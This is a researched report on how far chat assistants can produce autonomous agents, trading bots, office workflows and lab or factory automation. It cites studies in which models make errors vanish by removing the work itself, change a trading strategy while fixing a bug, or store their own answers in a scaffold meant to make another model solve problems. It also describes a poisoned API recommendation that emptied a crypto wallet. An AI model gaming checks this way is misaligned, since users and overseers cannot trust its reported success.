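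His working method at the time matches the middle of the test almost exactly. He usually started coding in ChatGPT on his phone, copied the result into Replit, a website that runs programs, and pasted it into GitHub's web page once it worked, because he still did not know how to use Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code. If he built BabyFoxAGI this way, it is a better example of a conversion than the famous original, since the code came from a chat assistant, a person pasted it into a machine, and the program then looked things up without asking. But he was describing a habit, and did not say how much of BabyFoxAGI's code came from ChatGPT.

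He reports finding such agents useful, within limits. Before a call with a large company, he would ask an agent to list the company's business units and propose three uses of language models for each. For a company with seven units, this produced 21 ideas. Writing the prompt took about 10 seconds and reading the results about 30, and he estimated that the same preparation would otherwise have taken 15 minutes. He often used another developer's version for this, because his own were less stable. He also advised people to start with work they wished they had time for, since an agent would at first do worse than a person. If his agent missed a business unit, he could make something up during the call.

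In October 2024 Nakajima released *BabyAGI 2o*, a much more powerful program that was still very short, at 174 lines. He calls it "the simplest self-building autonomous agent" (Nakajima, 2024). It starts with three tools: one runs code that the model has written and adds it to the list of tools, one installs packages, and one marks the task as completed. The program's instructions tell the model to create a tool when it needs information that is probably online, and not to ask the user for anything unless absolutely necessary.

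Someone might ask the program to summarise the headlines on a news site. It sends the request to a model, which replies with a function for downloading the page. The program runs this code to make the function available and reports back to the model, which replies with an instruction to use it. If a library is missing, the program includes the error text in its next request, and the model can reply with an instruction to install the library. The program repeats this cycle up to 50 times, with a two-second pause between rounds, automating the pasting, running and reporting that the swimmer did by hand.

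The model that runs the agent also writes new parts of it while it runs. The program runs whatever code the model supplies, so the model can do almost anything the user's account is allowed to do. The program also searches the machine for the names of API keys and lists them in the prompt as keys the model can access. Nakajima warns people to run the program in a safe environment, and says his own examples, which include a Halloween flyer, sometimes work. The tool for finishing a task returns a sentence stating that the task is complete without checking anything, so the model can stop whenever it judges that it has succeeded.

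BabyAGI 2o acts without approval. Who wrote it is less clear, because Nakajima does not mention how he made it in his description of the program. The closest evidence is in Every's account of an interview with him from the same month. *Building AI That Builds Itself* describes Nakajima coding "in bursts" with ChatGPT and Replit on his phone, which makes a chat assistant a likely author. But by then he had also built his own coding agent, Ditto, and Replit had introduced one too. If either agent wrote the program, no one had to copy its code out of an advice-only assistant.

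### OpenClaw and Moltbook

By 2026, this doubt applied to nearly every new agent. OpenClaw, the most popular that winter, is a scaffold that runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can work with files, browse the web and run commands. Peter Steinberger, a professional developer who had earlier founded a PDF software company, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot.

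Steinberger has been open about how little of the code he types. "I ship code I don't read", he told the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* in January 2026. He has also said that the first prototype took him an hour. AI therefore wrote a far larger and more capable agent than BabyAGI, and Steinberger relied on AI more heavily than Nakajima had. But he worked with coding agents, mainly OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run programs themselves. Even his prototype ran on an existing agent, since it connected WhatsApp to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. OpenClaw shows how easily one agent can be used to build another, but it does not test whether a person can get an agent from an AI that only gives advice.

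Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw, post and reply to one another. Schlicht announced that he "didn't write one line of code" for it and that AI had made his vision of the architecture a reality. His claim about authorship is stronger than Nakajima's, but it concerns a website that doesn't choose actions in pursuit of a goal, and the agents that visit it come from elsewhere. In his post, he also doesn't specify whether the "AI" was a chat assistant or a coding agent.

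The number of agents on Moltbook is not good evidence of autonomous activity either. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. Wiz had found that outsiders could access the site's database, including the credentials agents used to log in.

The table applies the test for a conversion to each case.

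| Case and date | Builder's skill | Time taken | Author of the code | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HustleGPT, March 2023 | Designer | None needed for an agent | No agent code | Fails: Fall carried out each step |
| GPT-4 loop test, reported March 2023 | AI safety researchers | Unknown | No sign that GPT-4 wrote the loop | Not a test of conversion: researchers supplied the loop |
| BabyAGI, original, March 2023 | Investor who had written scripts since school | Two days, about 50 prompts | GPT-4, by Nakajima's account at the time | Fails: the program only produced text |
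| BabyAGI with LangChain's search tool, 2023 | Professional developers | Unknown | GPT-4 for the original loop; apparently developers for the version that acts | Passes only in part: people built the acting version |
| Auto-GPT, March 2023 | Trained game developer | More than a month, by Richards's account | Apparently Richards | Fails: no evidence that a chat assistant wrote it |
| BabyFoxAGI, late 2023 | As for BabyAGI | Unknown | Probably ChatGPT in large part, judging by Nakajima's habits | Probably passes |
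| BabyAGI 2o, October 2024 | As for BabyAGI | Unknown | Possibly ChatGPT, possibly a coding agent | Uncertain: it acts unattended, but its author is unclear |
| OpenClaw, November 2025 | Experienced professional developer | One hour for the prototype | Mostly coding agents, by Steinberger's account | Fails: the AI that wrote it could already act |
| Moltbook, January 2026 | Technology entrepreneur | Unknown | AI of an unstated kind, by Schlicht's account | Does not apply: it is a website for agents |

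## Did trading bots written by chat assistants work?

A trading bot acts when it places an order, whereas the original BabyAGI only planned. The bot's owner can measure the result in money.

### The parts of a bot

A simple bot has four parts: a price feed, a rule, an order sent to an exchange, and a limit on losses. Suppose someone wants to buy a cryptocurrency whenever its price falls below its ten-day average, and asks a chat assistant for a program. In outline, the reply might be:

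```
 1  KEY = the exchange's API key, read from a private file
 2
 3  each minute:
 4      price = latest price from the exchange
 5      average = mean price over the last ten days
 6      if the account has lost 10% since the start:
 7          sell everything and stop the program
 8      if price < average and the account holds no coins:
 9          order the exchange to buy $100 worth
10      if price > average and the account holds coins:
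11          order the exchange to sell them
```

Lines 4 and 5 are the price feed, and lines 6 and 7 limit the losses. The other lines contain the trading rule and its orders. A chat assistant can write every line, while the owner supplies the exchange account, its API key and the money.

This bot, like most that people get from chat assistants, is a fixed program. It trades unattended, but it tests only how well the model can design a bot.

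*Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger example called TiMi. Several language models study the market, write a bot and revise it after simulated runs. The finished bot trades on its own. At set intervals it picks markets with enough activity, places orders at several prices around the latest one, and closes each position when it reaches a preset profit or loss. Its code keeps the strategy, the functions that calculate indicators and send orders, and the adjustable numbers in three separate layers, so a revision can change a number without touching the rest.

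### Did the programs do what their users asked?

It is now relatively easy to get a program that runs, but the program may never trade. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh et al., 2026) gave 17 models 400 descriptions of trading strategies, mostly from Reddit and other websites, and ran the resulting programs on past prices. On the first try, 98.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's programs ran to the end, but only 77.2% made any trades. Programs that didn't trade usually had a condition so strict that the data never met it, and an owner could easily mistake such a bot for a cautious one.

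A second model read the code and judged that 75.8% of the programs matched their descriptions. When the researchers sent back error reports and allowed up to ten tries, the share rose to 97.5%. Three tries were enough for 95.2%, so the cycle of pasting, running and reporting back works well here. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *AlphaForgeBench* that, across 633 real strategy descriptions, over 96% of the programs from each of six models ran.

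However, models are poor at judging what code will do by reading it. In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) compared the programs' actions instead. They assembled trading rules from standard parts, had one model restate each rule in traders' slang, and asked other models to program it. They then ran the original program and the model's version on the same two years of Bitcoin prices, checking at 15-minute intervals in the data whether both called for the same position.

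Claude Opus 5.5 completed 200 of these tasks. All its programs ran, and 57.5% behaved exactly as requested. Another 27.5% ran normally but differed from the request in more than a tenth of the periods when either they or the correct programs were trading. Wang and colleagues gave these 55 faulty programs to the judge from QuantCode-Bench, which approved all of them. The same judge rejected all seven programs that implemented a completely different strategy, so it detected wrong strategies but missed errors in how the right ones were programmed.

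One mistake found in the faulty programs can disable the limit on losses. Suppose a bot buys a coin at $100 and should sell if the price falls 5%, to $95. If the code recalculates the limit from the latest price every 15 minutes, the coin can slide to $50 without falling 5% in any 15-minute interval, and the bot will not sell.

These tasks were deliberately complicated, and chat assistants would probably do better on a simple request like the ten-day average. But Opus 5.5 helped write the test's reference library, which may have given it an advantage.

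When a model fixes a bug in a trading bot, it can also change the bot's strategy. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported cases of this in *SysTradeBench*, which tested 17 models on 12 standard strategies. An owner who saw the error disappear would have no reason to suspect that the bot now followed a different rule.

### How a worthless strategy passes a test on past prices

A bot can follow its owner's trading rule perfectly and still lose money if the rule is bad. Traders usually check a rule with a backtest, which simulates trading on past prices. They often summarise the result as a Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of the return. A strategy that earns 10% a year above the safe rate, with a variability of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

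Suppose someone gets 100 strategies from an assistant, none of which can predict anything, and tests each on one year of prices. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero. But a year is a short sample, and luck will scatter the measured ratios around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. (For T years of data, the standard deviation is about 1/√T.) Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, uses a standard formula for the best result that luck alone should produce among N strategies:

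best ≈ s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For N = 100 and s = 1, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. If the winning strategy's returns vary by 20% a year, its backtest will show a yearly return about 50 percentage points above the safe rate. Its expected return above that rate the following year is zero before trading costs.

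The best of ten strategies would score about 1.6, and the best of a thousand about 3.3. More data lowers these scores, so with four years of prices the best of 100 would score only about 1.3. The calculation assumes the strategies are independent, so the best of 100 variations on one idea would score lower.

Few beginners will deliberately test 100 strategies, but they can end up testing many without meaning to. Each time an owner reports a disappointing backtest to the assistant and asks for a better version, they start another trial, and they will naturally keep the version that scores highest. Reporting bad results and asking for a fix is therefore much less trustworthy for trading losses than for error messages, where it works well.

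Trading costs can also turn a rule that roughly breaks even into one that loses money. The typical rule in Wang and colleagues' randomly assembled collection lost 35.1% in two years, but would have lost only 0.6% without these costs. Each purchase or sale cost 0.06%, so buying and selling once cost 0.12%. A bot that trades its whole account can lose 35% to these costs by buying and selling about 360 times, or roughly once every two days.

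A third problem is that a language model's training data may cover the test period. If the model uses that data to design a strategy that buys the companies that did well, the backtest partly measures the model's recall of its training data.

Published research often fails to rule these problems out. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on language models and trading, 75 of which contained a trading test. Of these, 51% deducted no costs, and the median test covered 12 months. In 51 papers, the test period might have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of them did not control for this. Language models classified the papers for the audit, but a script checked the quotations they gave as support, and a second pass on 18 papers mostly agreed with the first.

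### Returns compared with simply holding

Zhang and colleagues' AlphaForgeBench has one of the largest collections of returns from strategies that models wrote as code. On 270 further requests, which ranged from complete rules to a bare investment goal, the models' strategies returned an average of between 13% and 21% a year from 2021 to 2025, with a stated charge of 0.1% per trade. These figures are hard to interpret because the main results tables compare the models only with one another, not with buying and holding the same shares and coins.

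Gencay made that comparison, using GPT-4.1 to design 100 strategies for US shares from a fixed menu of indicators and rules. GPT-4.1 wrote no code, so the experiment tests its trading ideas, not its programming. Gencay picked the strategy that performed best on prices from 2017 to 2021, then tested it on the following four years, deducting commissions and other costs. Gencay repeated the procedure with Claude Sonnet 5. SPY, in the last row, is a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

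| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Total return, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of GPT-4.1's 100 proposals | 1.69 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
| Best of Claude Sonnet 5's 100 proposals | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Holding the shares in equal amounts | 1.15 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
| Holding SPY | 0.98 | 0.67 | +51.5% |

GPT-4.1's best strategy looked better than holding at first, but not when tested on new prices. In five smaller searches, GPT-4.1 found strategies that stayed profitable, earning 26% to 33% over the four years, but they still earned less than holding. Gencay could not rule out luck for any of them. Four years is too short to do so, since confirming a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would take about eleven years.

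In Zhang's *Hard to Fool* (2026), a model proposed selling one kind of option on a Nasdaq fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule scored 2.94 on the first set of prices and 3.34 on the second, but only 0.26 on a third set that Zhang had reserved for a single final test. It still made a little money on that set, but its average profit per trade had fallen by about 90%.

*MadEvolve* (2026) describes a more successful case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrote parts of an existing trading strategy, and 170 of its 200 changes ran. On prices from January to October 2025, which had not been used to select it, the best version made $340,326 after allowing for the effect of its own orders on the market. That was about 58% of its profit in the previous round of testing, and profits fell much more in the other cases. But the search changed only how the program placed its orders and how much it traded.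 Its advantage still came from the original strategy's price forecasts.

Song and colleagues also report that TiMi made stable profits in live trading across more than 200 markets. This is the best evidence here that a bot written by models can make money without a model inside it. But the team was evaluating its own system, and a person asking a chat assistant for a bot would have none of TiMi's tools for testing and revision.

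### When a model chooses every trade

In the best-known experiments in AI trading, the models made the trading decisions themselves. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies with identical prompts. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost money, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives somewhat different figures for the four losers, but in both accounts the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000. Nof1 said that trading costs dominated the early results because the models traded too often for small gains.

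One contest of this length cannot show which model trades best. In a six-week live test by the University of Hong Kong (HKU), Qwen again came out ahead, gaining nearly 10%, but DeepSeek lost the most, 15.1%.

Larger samples give little reason to think the models have an advantage. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real cryptocurrency. A model traded each account for 21 days, and 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. The market charged an unusually high 2.3% per trade, which explains some of the losses. In a second group, mostly trading with pretend money, 15% of the agents were ahead over a week, compared with 53% of ordinary traders on the same exchange. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that some agents beat SPY, but their trades were no better than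 buying random shares from the same industries.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) retested earlier systems over two decades and more than a hundred shares and funds, and most of the systems' reported advantage disappeared.

A fixed program always makes the same trades when given the same data, and an owner who puts a model inside the bot loses that guarantee. Zhang and colleagues found that a model choosing trades directly could produce a different series of trades each time it saw the same prices, even with its random variation switched off. These results don't show whether a fixed bot will make money.

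Fixed rules may also be better at limiting losses. Barton and colleagues tried requiring agents to calculate how close a trade was to forced closure, which happens when losses use up the money backing a position. Agents that stated this distance took the same risks anyway, and exchanges forcibly closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that did not state it. The researchers estimate that simple preset exits would have improved the result by 0.39% per position.

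### Fraud and a stolen wallet

On 25 January 2024, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a customer advisory titled *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*. It focused on trading platforms that promise huge returns from AI-created algorithms, according to the law firm Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024). Another law firm's account, Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Seeks Public Input on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also describes the advisory as a warning about fraudsters who exploit public interest in AI. The advisory is good evidence that people were selling false promises about AI bots, but it did not evaluate code that owners had obtained from chat assistants.

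Some fraudsters supply the code themselves and use ChatGPT's name to make it credible. They often offer an "MEV bot", a program that supposedly profits from the order in which a blockchain processes transactions. DailyCoin's *SlowMist Flags New Breed of MEV Scam Bots Targeting Crypto Users* relays the security company SlowMist's account of one version. The victim follows a tutorial, deposits cryptocurrency into the program and clicks "start", and a hidden instruction sends the deposit to the fraudster. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Traders lose $1 million to malicious "trading bot" software* cites an estimate by security researchers at SentinelLabs that similar programs, advertised in AI-generated videos, had taken more than $1 million.

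In these cases, a chat assistant may not have written any of the code. In advice reproduced in Binance's *Users Fall Victim to Revamped Old Scam*, SlowMist suggests asking ChatGPT or Claude to check such code for malicious behaviour. This is probably better than no check, but Wang and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on a model's approval.

In November 2024, a user known as r_cky0 asked ChatGPT for a bot to use with Pump.fun, a service for creating and trading novelty cryptocurrencies. CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reports that ChatGPT recommended a fraudulent website posing as an API for Solana, the blockchain that Pump.fun uses. The code sent this site the user's private key, the secret that controls a cryptocurrency wallet. Within 30 minutes, someone had emptied the wallet of about $2,500. SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, warned that criminals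 could plant malicious code in the data that models learn from.

Accounts differ on what the bot was for. heise online's *ChatGPT* calls it a "bump bot" for advertising the user's tokens, while Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, calls it a trading bot. Azuma adds that the code could have set up the bot the user wanted, so the program may have been adequate apart from the website it contacted.

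### An autonomous program and a profitable one

Chat assistants can probably produce autonomous trading programs, whether or not those programs make money. Current models nearly always produce trading code that runs, and a bot that loses money is still acting without approval. But most of the evidence comes from backtests, where a file of old prices replaces the live feed and the exchange. A backtest cannot show what the bot will do when an exchange rejects an order or the connection fails halfway through a sale. TiMi traded live, but there is no comparable record of the bots that ordinary users run at home, and people whose bots lost money have little reason to publish the results.

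The evidence that these bots achieve their owners' aim is much weaker. An owner who already has a sound forecast may get a program that trades on it well. If the owner also asks the model for the profitable idea, the best guess is that holding the asset would have earned more than the bot.

Trading rules written by people can fail too. Gencay tested a set of rules that a person had developed and used, applying them to a gold fund. From 2017 to 2025, the rules lost 13% after costs, while the fund gained 257%.

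## What happened when chat assistants wrote automation for offices, laboratories and machines?

Exchanges already accept orders from programs, so the owner of a trading bot needs little more than an account and an API key. Code for an office, a laboratory or a factory is useful only if someone gives it access to the company's mailbox, the robot or the valve.

### From an invoice to a payment request

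In an automation pipeline, an event triggers a chain of steps across several services, with no person between them. Suppose a small company wants to pay its suppliers without anyone retyping their invoices. In outline, its pipeline might look like this:

```
 1  when an email with an attachment reaches the accounts mailbox:
 2      text = read the attachment
 3      invoice = find the supplier, amount and bank details in text
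 4      if invoice is already in the ledger: stop
 5      order = the purchase order that matches invoice
 6      if no order matches, or the amounts differ:
 7          send invoice to the bookkeeper and stop
 8      (a person could approve the payment here)
 9      send a payment request to the bank
10      add invoice to the ledger
```

If line 8 stays empty, the bookkeeper sees only the exceptions, and every other invoice goes to the bank without approval. A person approves each payment if the program waits there for a click. The company can also have its bank hold every request until a director releases it, so that changing the code cannot remove the approval.

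Many people build such pipelines on n8n, a platform where users connect services in a visual editor. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. In one that resembles the example, a model extracts the details of an uploaded invoice, ordinary code looks for duplicates, and a person approves or archives unclear cases.

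Only 2.8% of the workflows have a detectable human approval step before an external action. In 26.5%, the model's output leads directly to an external action, such as sending a message, and in another 41.8% it passes only through automatic checks or other logic. Many of these designs are probably examples or tutorials, and companies may add approvals when they adopt them. The figures also don't show who wrote the workflows, but they still give some support to Gwern's claim that people will want to remove themselves from the process.

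A chat assistant could write an n8n workflow, because n8n can import workflows as text files. The user would import the file and connect the accounts.

### Workflows that run and workflows that do the job

In 2024, models were still poor at writing automation. In *WorkflowLLM*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2024) found that even GPT-4o had limited ability to compose workflows. They assembled 106,763 training examples, partly from Apple Shortcuts, to improve models' performance.

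*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 79 instructions for building workflows on Dify, a platform similar to n8n, and ran the resulting workflows on 237 test cases. Workflows from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed the format and consistency checks for 80.2% of the instructions but gave the requested result in only 60.2% of the test cases. The second figure may overstate success, because a workflow whose only output was a file passed if the file was of the right type. Most models did worse as the user revised the request over several rounds. Up to five automatic repair attempts raised GPT-5.2's success rate by only six percentage points.

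The gap was wider at IBM. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 29 real requests from users of the company's automation platform, such as finding and closing particular network ports. In the better of two set-ups, 74.1% to 97.8% of attempts produced a valid workflow, depending on the model. Another model then judged whether a sample of the valid workflows met the requests. The best model satisfied 55.2% of the requests.

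The model with the most valid workflows satisfied only 6.9%. It often returned a workflow containing only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable. The automatic check accepted these workflows, although anyone who opened the file would have noticed the problem. The researchers did not run the workflows. The 55.2% may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues found that a model judge approved faulty trading code.

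Newer models do better, at least at producing something that runs. Apache SeaTunnel's *Model Benchmark* reports a July 2026 test of 100 tasks for SeaTunnel, a tool that moves data between systems. The three best models wrote instructions that passed a check on 89% to 93% of tasks, but only 74% to 85% also ran against real databases. GPT-5.6 Terra came first on the check and third when the jobs ran. Given the error messages, the models fixed 47% of the failures that had appeared only when the jobs ran.

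Claude Fable 5 finished outside the top three because it asked clarifying questions where the test called for choosing sensible defaults. In a chat, the user could have answered them.

| Test | Tasks | Best share that passed checks on the text | Best share that ran | Best share that did what the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat2Workflow* | 79 instructions, 237 test cases | 80.2% | No separate figure | 60.2% |
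| Wrenn and colleagues | 29 requests | 97.8% | No test | 55.2%, by a model's judgement |
| Apache SeaTunnel | 100 tasks | 93% | 85% | No separate figure |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the rows do not show progress over time. *Introducing AutomationBench* (Clifton, 2026) describes a benchmark from Zapier, a commercial service similar to n8n, that tests models on carrying out workflows themselves, not on writing them.

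A workflow that runs but does the wrong thing can be more harmful than one that fails. If the assistant left out line 4 of the invoice pipeline, the program would run without errors but pay the same invoice twice whenever a supplier sent a reminder.

### Laboratory robots

In *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023) asked models to program the OT-2, a robot that moves liquids between containers, to replace the liquid in which cells were growing. One prompt listed every step, while another gave little more than the goal. A program ran each script in the manufacturer's simulator and sent any error message back to the model, for up to five attempts.

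With the detailed prompt, GPT-4's first script ran in 13 of 22 sessions, and 21 sessions had a script that ran by the fifth attempt. With the vaguer prompt, it succeeded in 3 of 17 sessions at first and 12 by the end. It also worked out which of the available liquids should wash the cells and which should feed them, although the prompt did not explain this.

The simulator could detect only whether a script ran. When the researchers tried a longer procedure, GPT-4's script passed, but a close reading showed that it had avoided the errors by not carrying out the experiment, much like the empty workflows at IBM. A model that receives only error messages can get rid of the errors by removing the work that caused them.

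These scripts never controlled a physical robot. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a later experiment with a real one, in which a person loaded a model's scripts and pasted any error messages back to the model.

A real robot can also fail in ways that a simulator will not detect. *AEGIS* (Priyanka V., 2026) describes a valid script that reuses a pipette tip and contaminates the control, the sample that should contain none of the material under test. Even a correct script can fail because of an air bubble or a missing tip, and the OT-2 lacks the pressure sensors that more expensive robots use to detect such problems. The experiment would then produce a wrong result.

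### Factory controllers

A programmable logic controller is an industrial computer that continuously repeats a program to read sensors and switch motors, valves or lamps. In *ChatGPT for PLC/DCS Control Logic Generation*, Koziolek, Gruener and Ashiwal (2023) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, 100 requests that ranged from a simple counter to the shutdown of a steel plant.

Researchers at the engineering company ABB were surprised that ChatGPT often wrote correct code in a specialised industrial language. But they revised their prompts until they got useful or interesting answers, judged most of these by reading them, and compiled only a few. They ran none of the programs on a plant, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the study.

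In one program, written to control a traffic light, ChatGPT added a yellow lamp that nobody had requested, but the program never turned it on. The program also lacked the code for reading the sensors and switching the lamps. Koziolek and colleagues attributed both problems to a vague prompt and gave the answer five points out of five, but warned that answers can contain subtle errors that compiling will not reveal and that experienced engineers must still check them.

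Companies soon sold chat tools for this work. *Spec2Control* (2025) names products from Siemens and B&R, among others, and notes that nobody had tested them systematically on large projects. Tests have since become more demanding. *PLCWorld* (2026) has each model write 300 programs without tools or feedback, then runs them in a simulated plant under 1,419 sets of conditions.

One of the newest systems, described in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026), is an assistant that has detailed information about a particular plant. Its access can extend beyond chat to installing a program on the equipment, but an engineer still has to approve every step that has real effects.

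The engineer approves the program's installation but not each later valve movement, so a generated control program acts without approval for each action almost by definition. Factories relied on unattended controllers long before chat assistants existed. The generated program is also fixed, and the only new element is that a chat assistant wrote it.

### Drones, robot arms and a robot dog

In Microsoft's experiments for *ChatGPT for Robotics* (2023), Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues wrote a library of functions for each robot, with descriptive names such as `fly_to`, and listed them in the prompt. ChatGPT then wrote programs that combined these functions. A person checked the code by reading it or running it in a simulator, told ChatGPT about any problems, and then used the code on the robot.

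When a user said they were thirsty, ChatGPT asked what kind of drink they wanted and wrote code that sent a real drone to a carton of coconut water. It also used a robot arm to arrange coloured blocks into the Microsoft logo.

ChatGPT made more mistakes when asked to steer a simulated drone around obstacles. The program did not turn the drone back towards its goal after each step, and it ignored the drone's current direction when calculating the next one. ChatGPT corrected both mistakes after a person described them, but the published code has another fault. If the way ahead is blocked, the program turns the drone by 30 degrees and checks again, but it calculates every further turn from the original direction, so a drone that is also blocked at 30 degrees would stay there and check the same direction forever.

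Vemprala and colleagues concluded that nobody should give such tools full control of a robot, especially where safety is at stake.

People have contributed less and less of the programming since then. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, had to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Anthropic's model Claude took about half as long as the team that could not. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, returned to the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*, a researcher mainly connected a laptop to the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and the move from one task to the next. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reports that the model was about 20 times faster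 than the best team from the earlier experiment, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

In this second experiment, the model worked inside a coding agent and a person approved its commands, so it was not a conversion. Many recent successes in robotics are not conversions either, because they come from agents that can run and revise their own code. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes frontier models that can control a robot arm directly, choosing each position of the gripper from camera images. In Microsoft's drone experiments, the model only wrote the code that controlled the drone.

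### The equipment that was already there

Microsoft's researchers also asked ChatGPT to program a household robot to make an omelette, and varied what they told it about the robot. With no list of functions, it wrote a program that only printed messages such as "Whisking the ingredients together...". With function names but no explanations, it used values that did not exist, such as a location for the eggs. It wrote a usable sequence of movements only when it was given a description of each function.

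All three programs came from the same model, but only the last could have controlled a robot. Much of the skill came from functions that people had written. For example, a single call to `move_to` can start separate software that plans a route and avoids obstacles. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they succeeded less often as the researchers removed such ready-made functions. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a later overview, also reports that coding agents' success depends on how much detail the robot's interface handles for them.

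These cases show a limit to the old argument about asking an advice-only AI for an agent. The AI can supply the program, but the program can act only through equipment that someone has built, connected and given it permission to use. The code does nothing for someone with no robot or bank account. But this is little protection where the equipment is easy to buy. The OT-2's API has a public manual, and much office work is already done through services that accept requests from programs.

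The owner of the equipment can also limit what the code does. A bank can refuse payments above a certain amount, and a robot's functions can block movement near a person, even if the program calls for it. Such a limit is less independent if the assistant that wrote the program also wrote the limit. Ten of the 100 requests to ChatGPT for factory code were for interlocks, which are safety rules such as closing a valve before a tank overflows.

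| Setting | What the person had to supply | Main checks before use | Likely cost of an error in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | Accounts, and permission to use them | Format checks, sometimes a test run | A wrong payment or message, which the company can sometimes correct |
| Laboratories | A robot, containers, liquids and someone to load them | A simulator, sometimes a close reading | Wasted samples, or a false result that nobody notices |
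| Factories and robots | The machine, its sensors, and either a function library or an engineer to connect the code | Reading, compiling or simulation | Damage, lost production or injury |

The experiments were much less risky, because most used simulators or small robots under supervision. In real use, people seem to keep more approval steps where mistakes are serious. Few public n8n workflows wait for a person's approval, whereas the newest factory assistant requires an engineer to approve every step with real effects. The comparison isn't fair, because the workflows are public templates and the assistant is a research prototype, but the difference fits Gwern's concession that fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

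## How well do language models build agents when this is measured?

Nakajima and Steinberger chose their own projects and judged the results themselves. In a controlled test, researchers give a model a task, let it build an agent, and score the agent on cases the model has not seen. The builder model writes the scaffold, and the target model runs inside it. One model can fill both roles, but researchers often use a cheaper model as the target.

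### GPT-4 as a designer of agents

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used GPT-4 as the builder and GPT-3.5 as the target. They wrote a framework of about 100 lines that could already query a model, so GPT-4 only had to write one function, which received a question and returned an answer. In outline, the search went like this:

```
 1  archive = designs by people, with their scores
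 2  repeat 30 times:
 3      design = ask GPT-4 for a new idea and its code, given archive
 4      ask GPT-4 to review and revise design, twice
 5      score = run design on practice questions
 6      if the code fails: send GPT-4 the error, up to five times
 7      add design and score to archive
```

The archive began with designs researchers already used, such as having several models debate the answer. On new maths problems, the best design from the search answered 53.4% correctly, compared with 39.0% for the best of seven human designs. On reading comprehension, it scored 79.4 against 65.8. On graduate-level science questions, it led by only three percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

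This experiment is close to the swimmer's situation because GPT-4 returned only text. A program pasted and ran the code and reported the results, but a patient person could have done the same. However, the finished agents only answered questions. Like the original BabyAGI, they took no actions in the world, so they would fail the last part of the test for a conversion. Models much stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 now exist, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

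### A scaffold for GPT-3.5

Later in 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One task is to write a scaffold that gets GPT-3.5 to solve as many as it can of 165 competition problems in the programming language Rust. The score is the number of solutions that compile and pass hidden tests. METR's reference scaffold solves 21. It generates 18 attempts at each problem with GPT-3.5, discards those that fail to compile or to pass the public tests, and chooses among the rest by vote.

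In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, with different background material. In one run, the model spent nearly four hours adjusting prompts, settings and the number of attempts, and reached 39 problems. More than two hours later, it began writing Rust solutions itself and storing them in the program, which raised the total to 68. In the other run, the model had notes on 22 earlier attempts, including a recommendation to store solutions. It did this within the first hour and reached 78.

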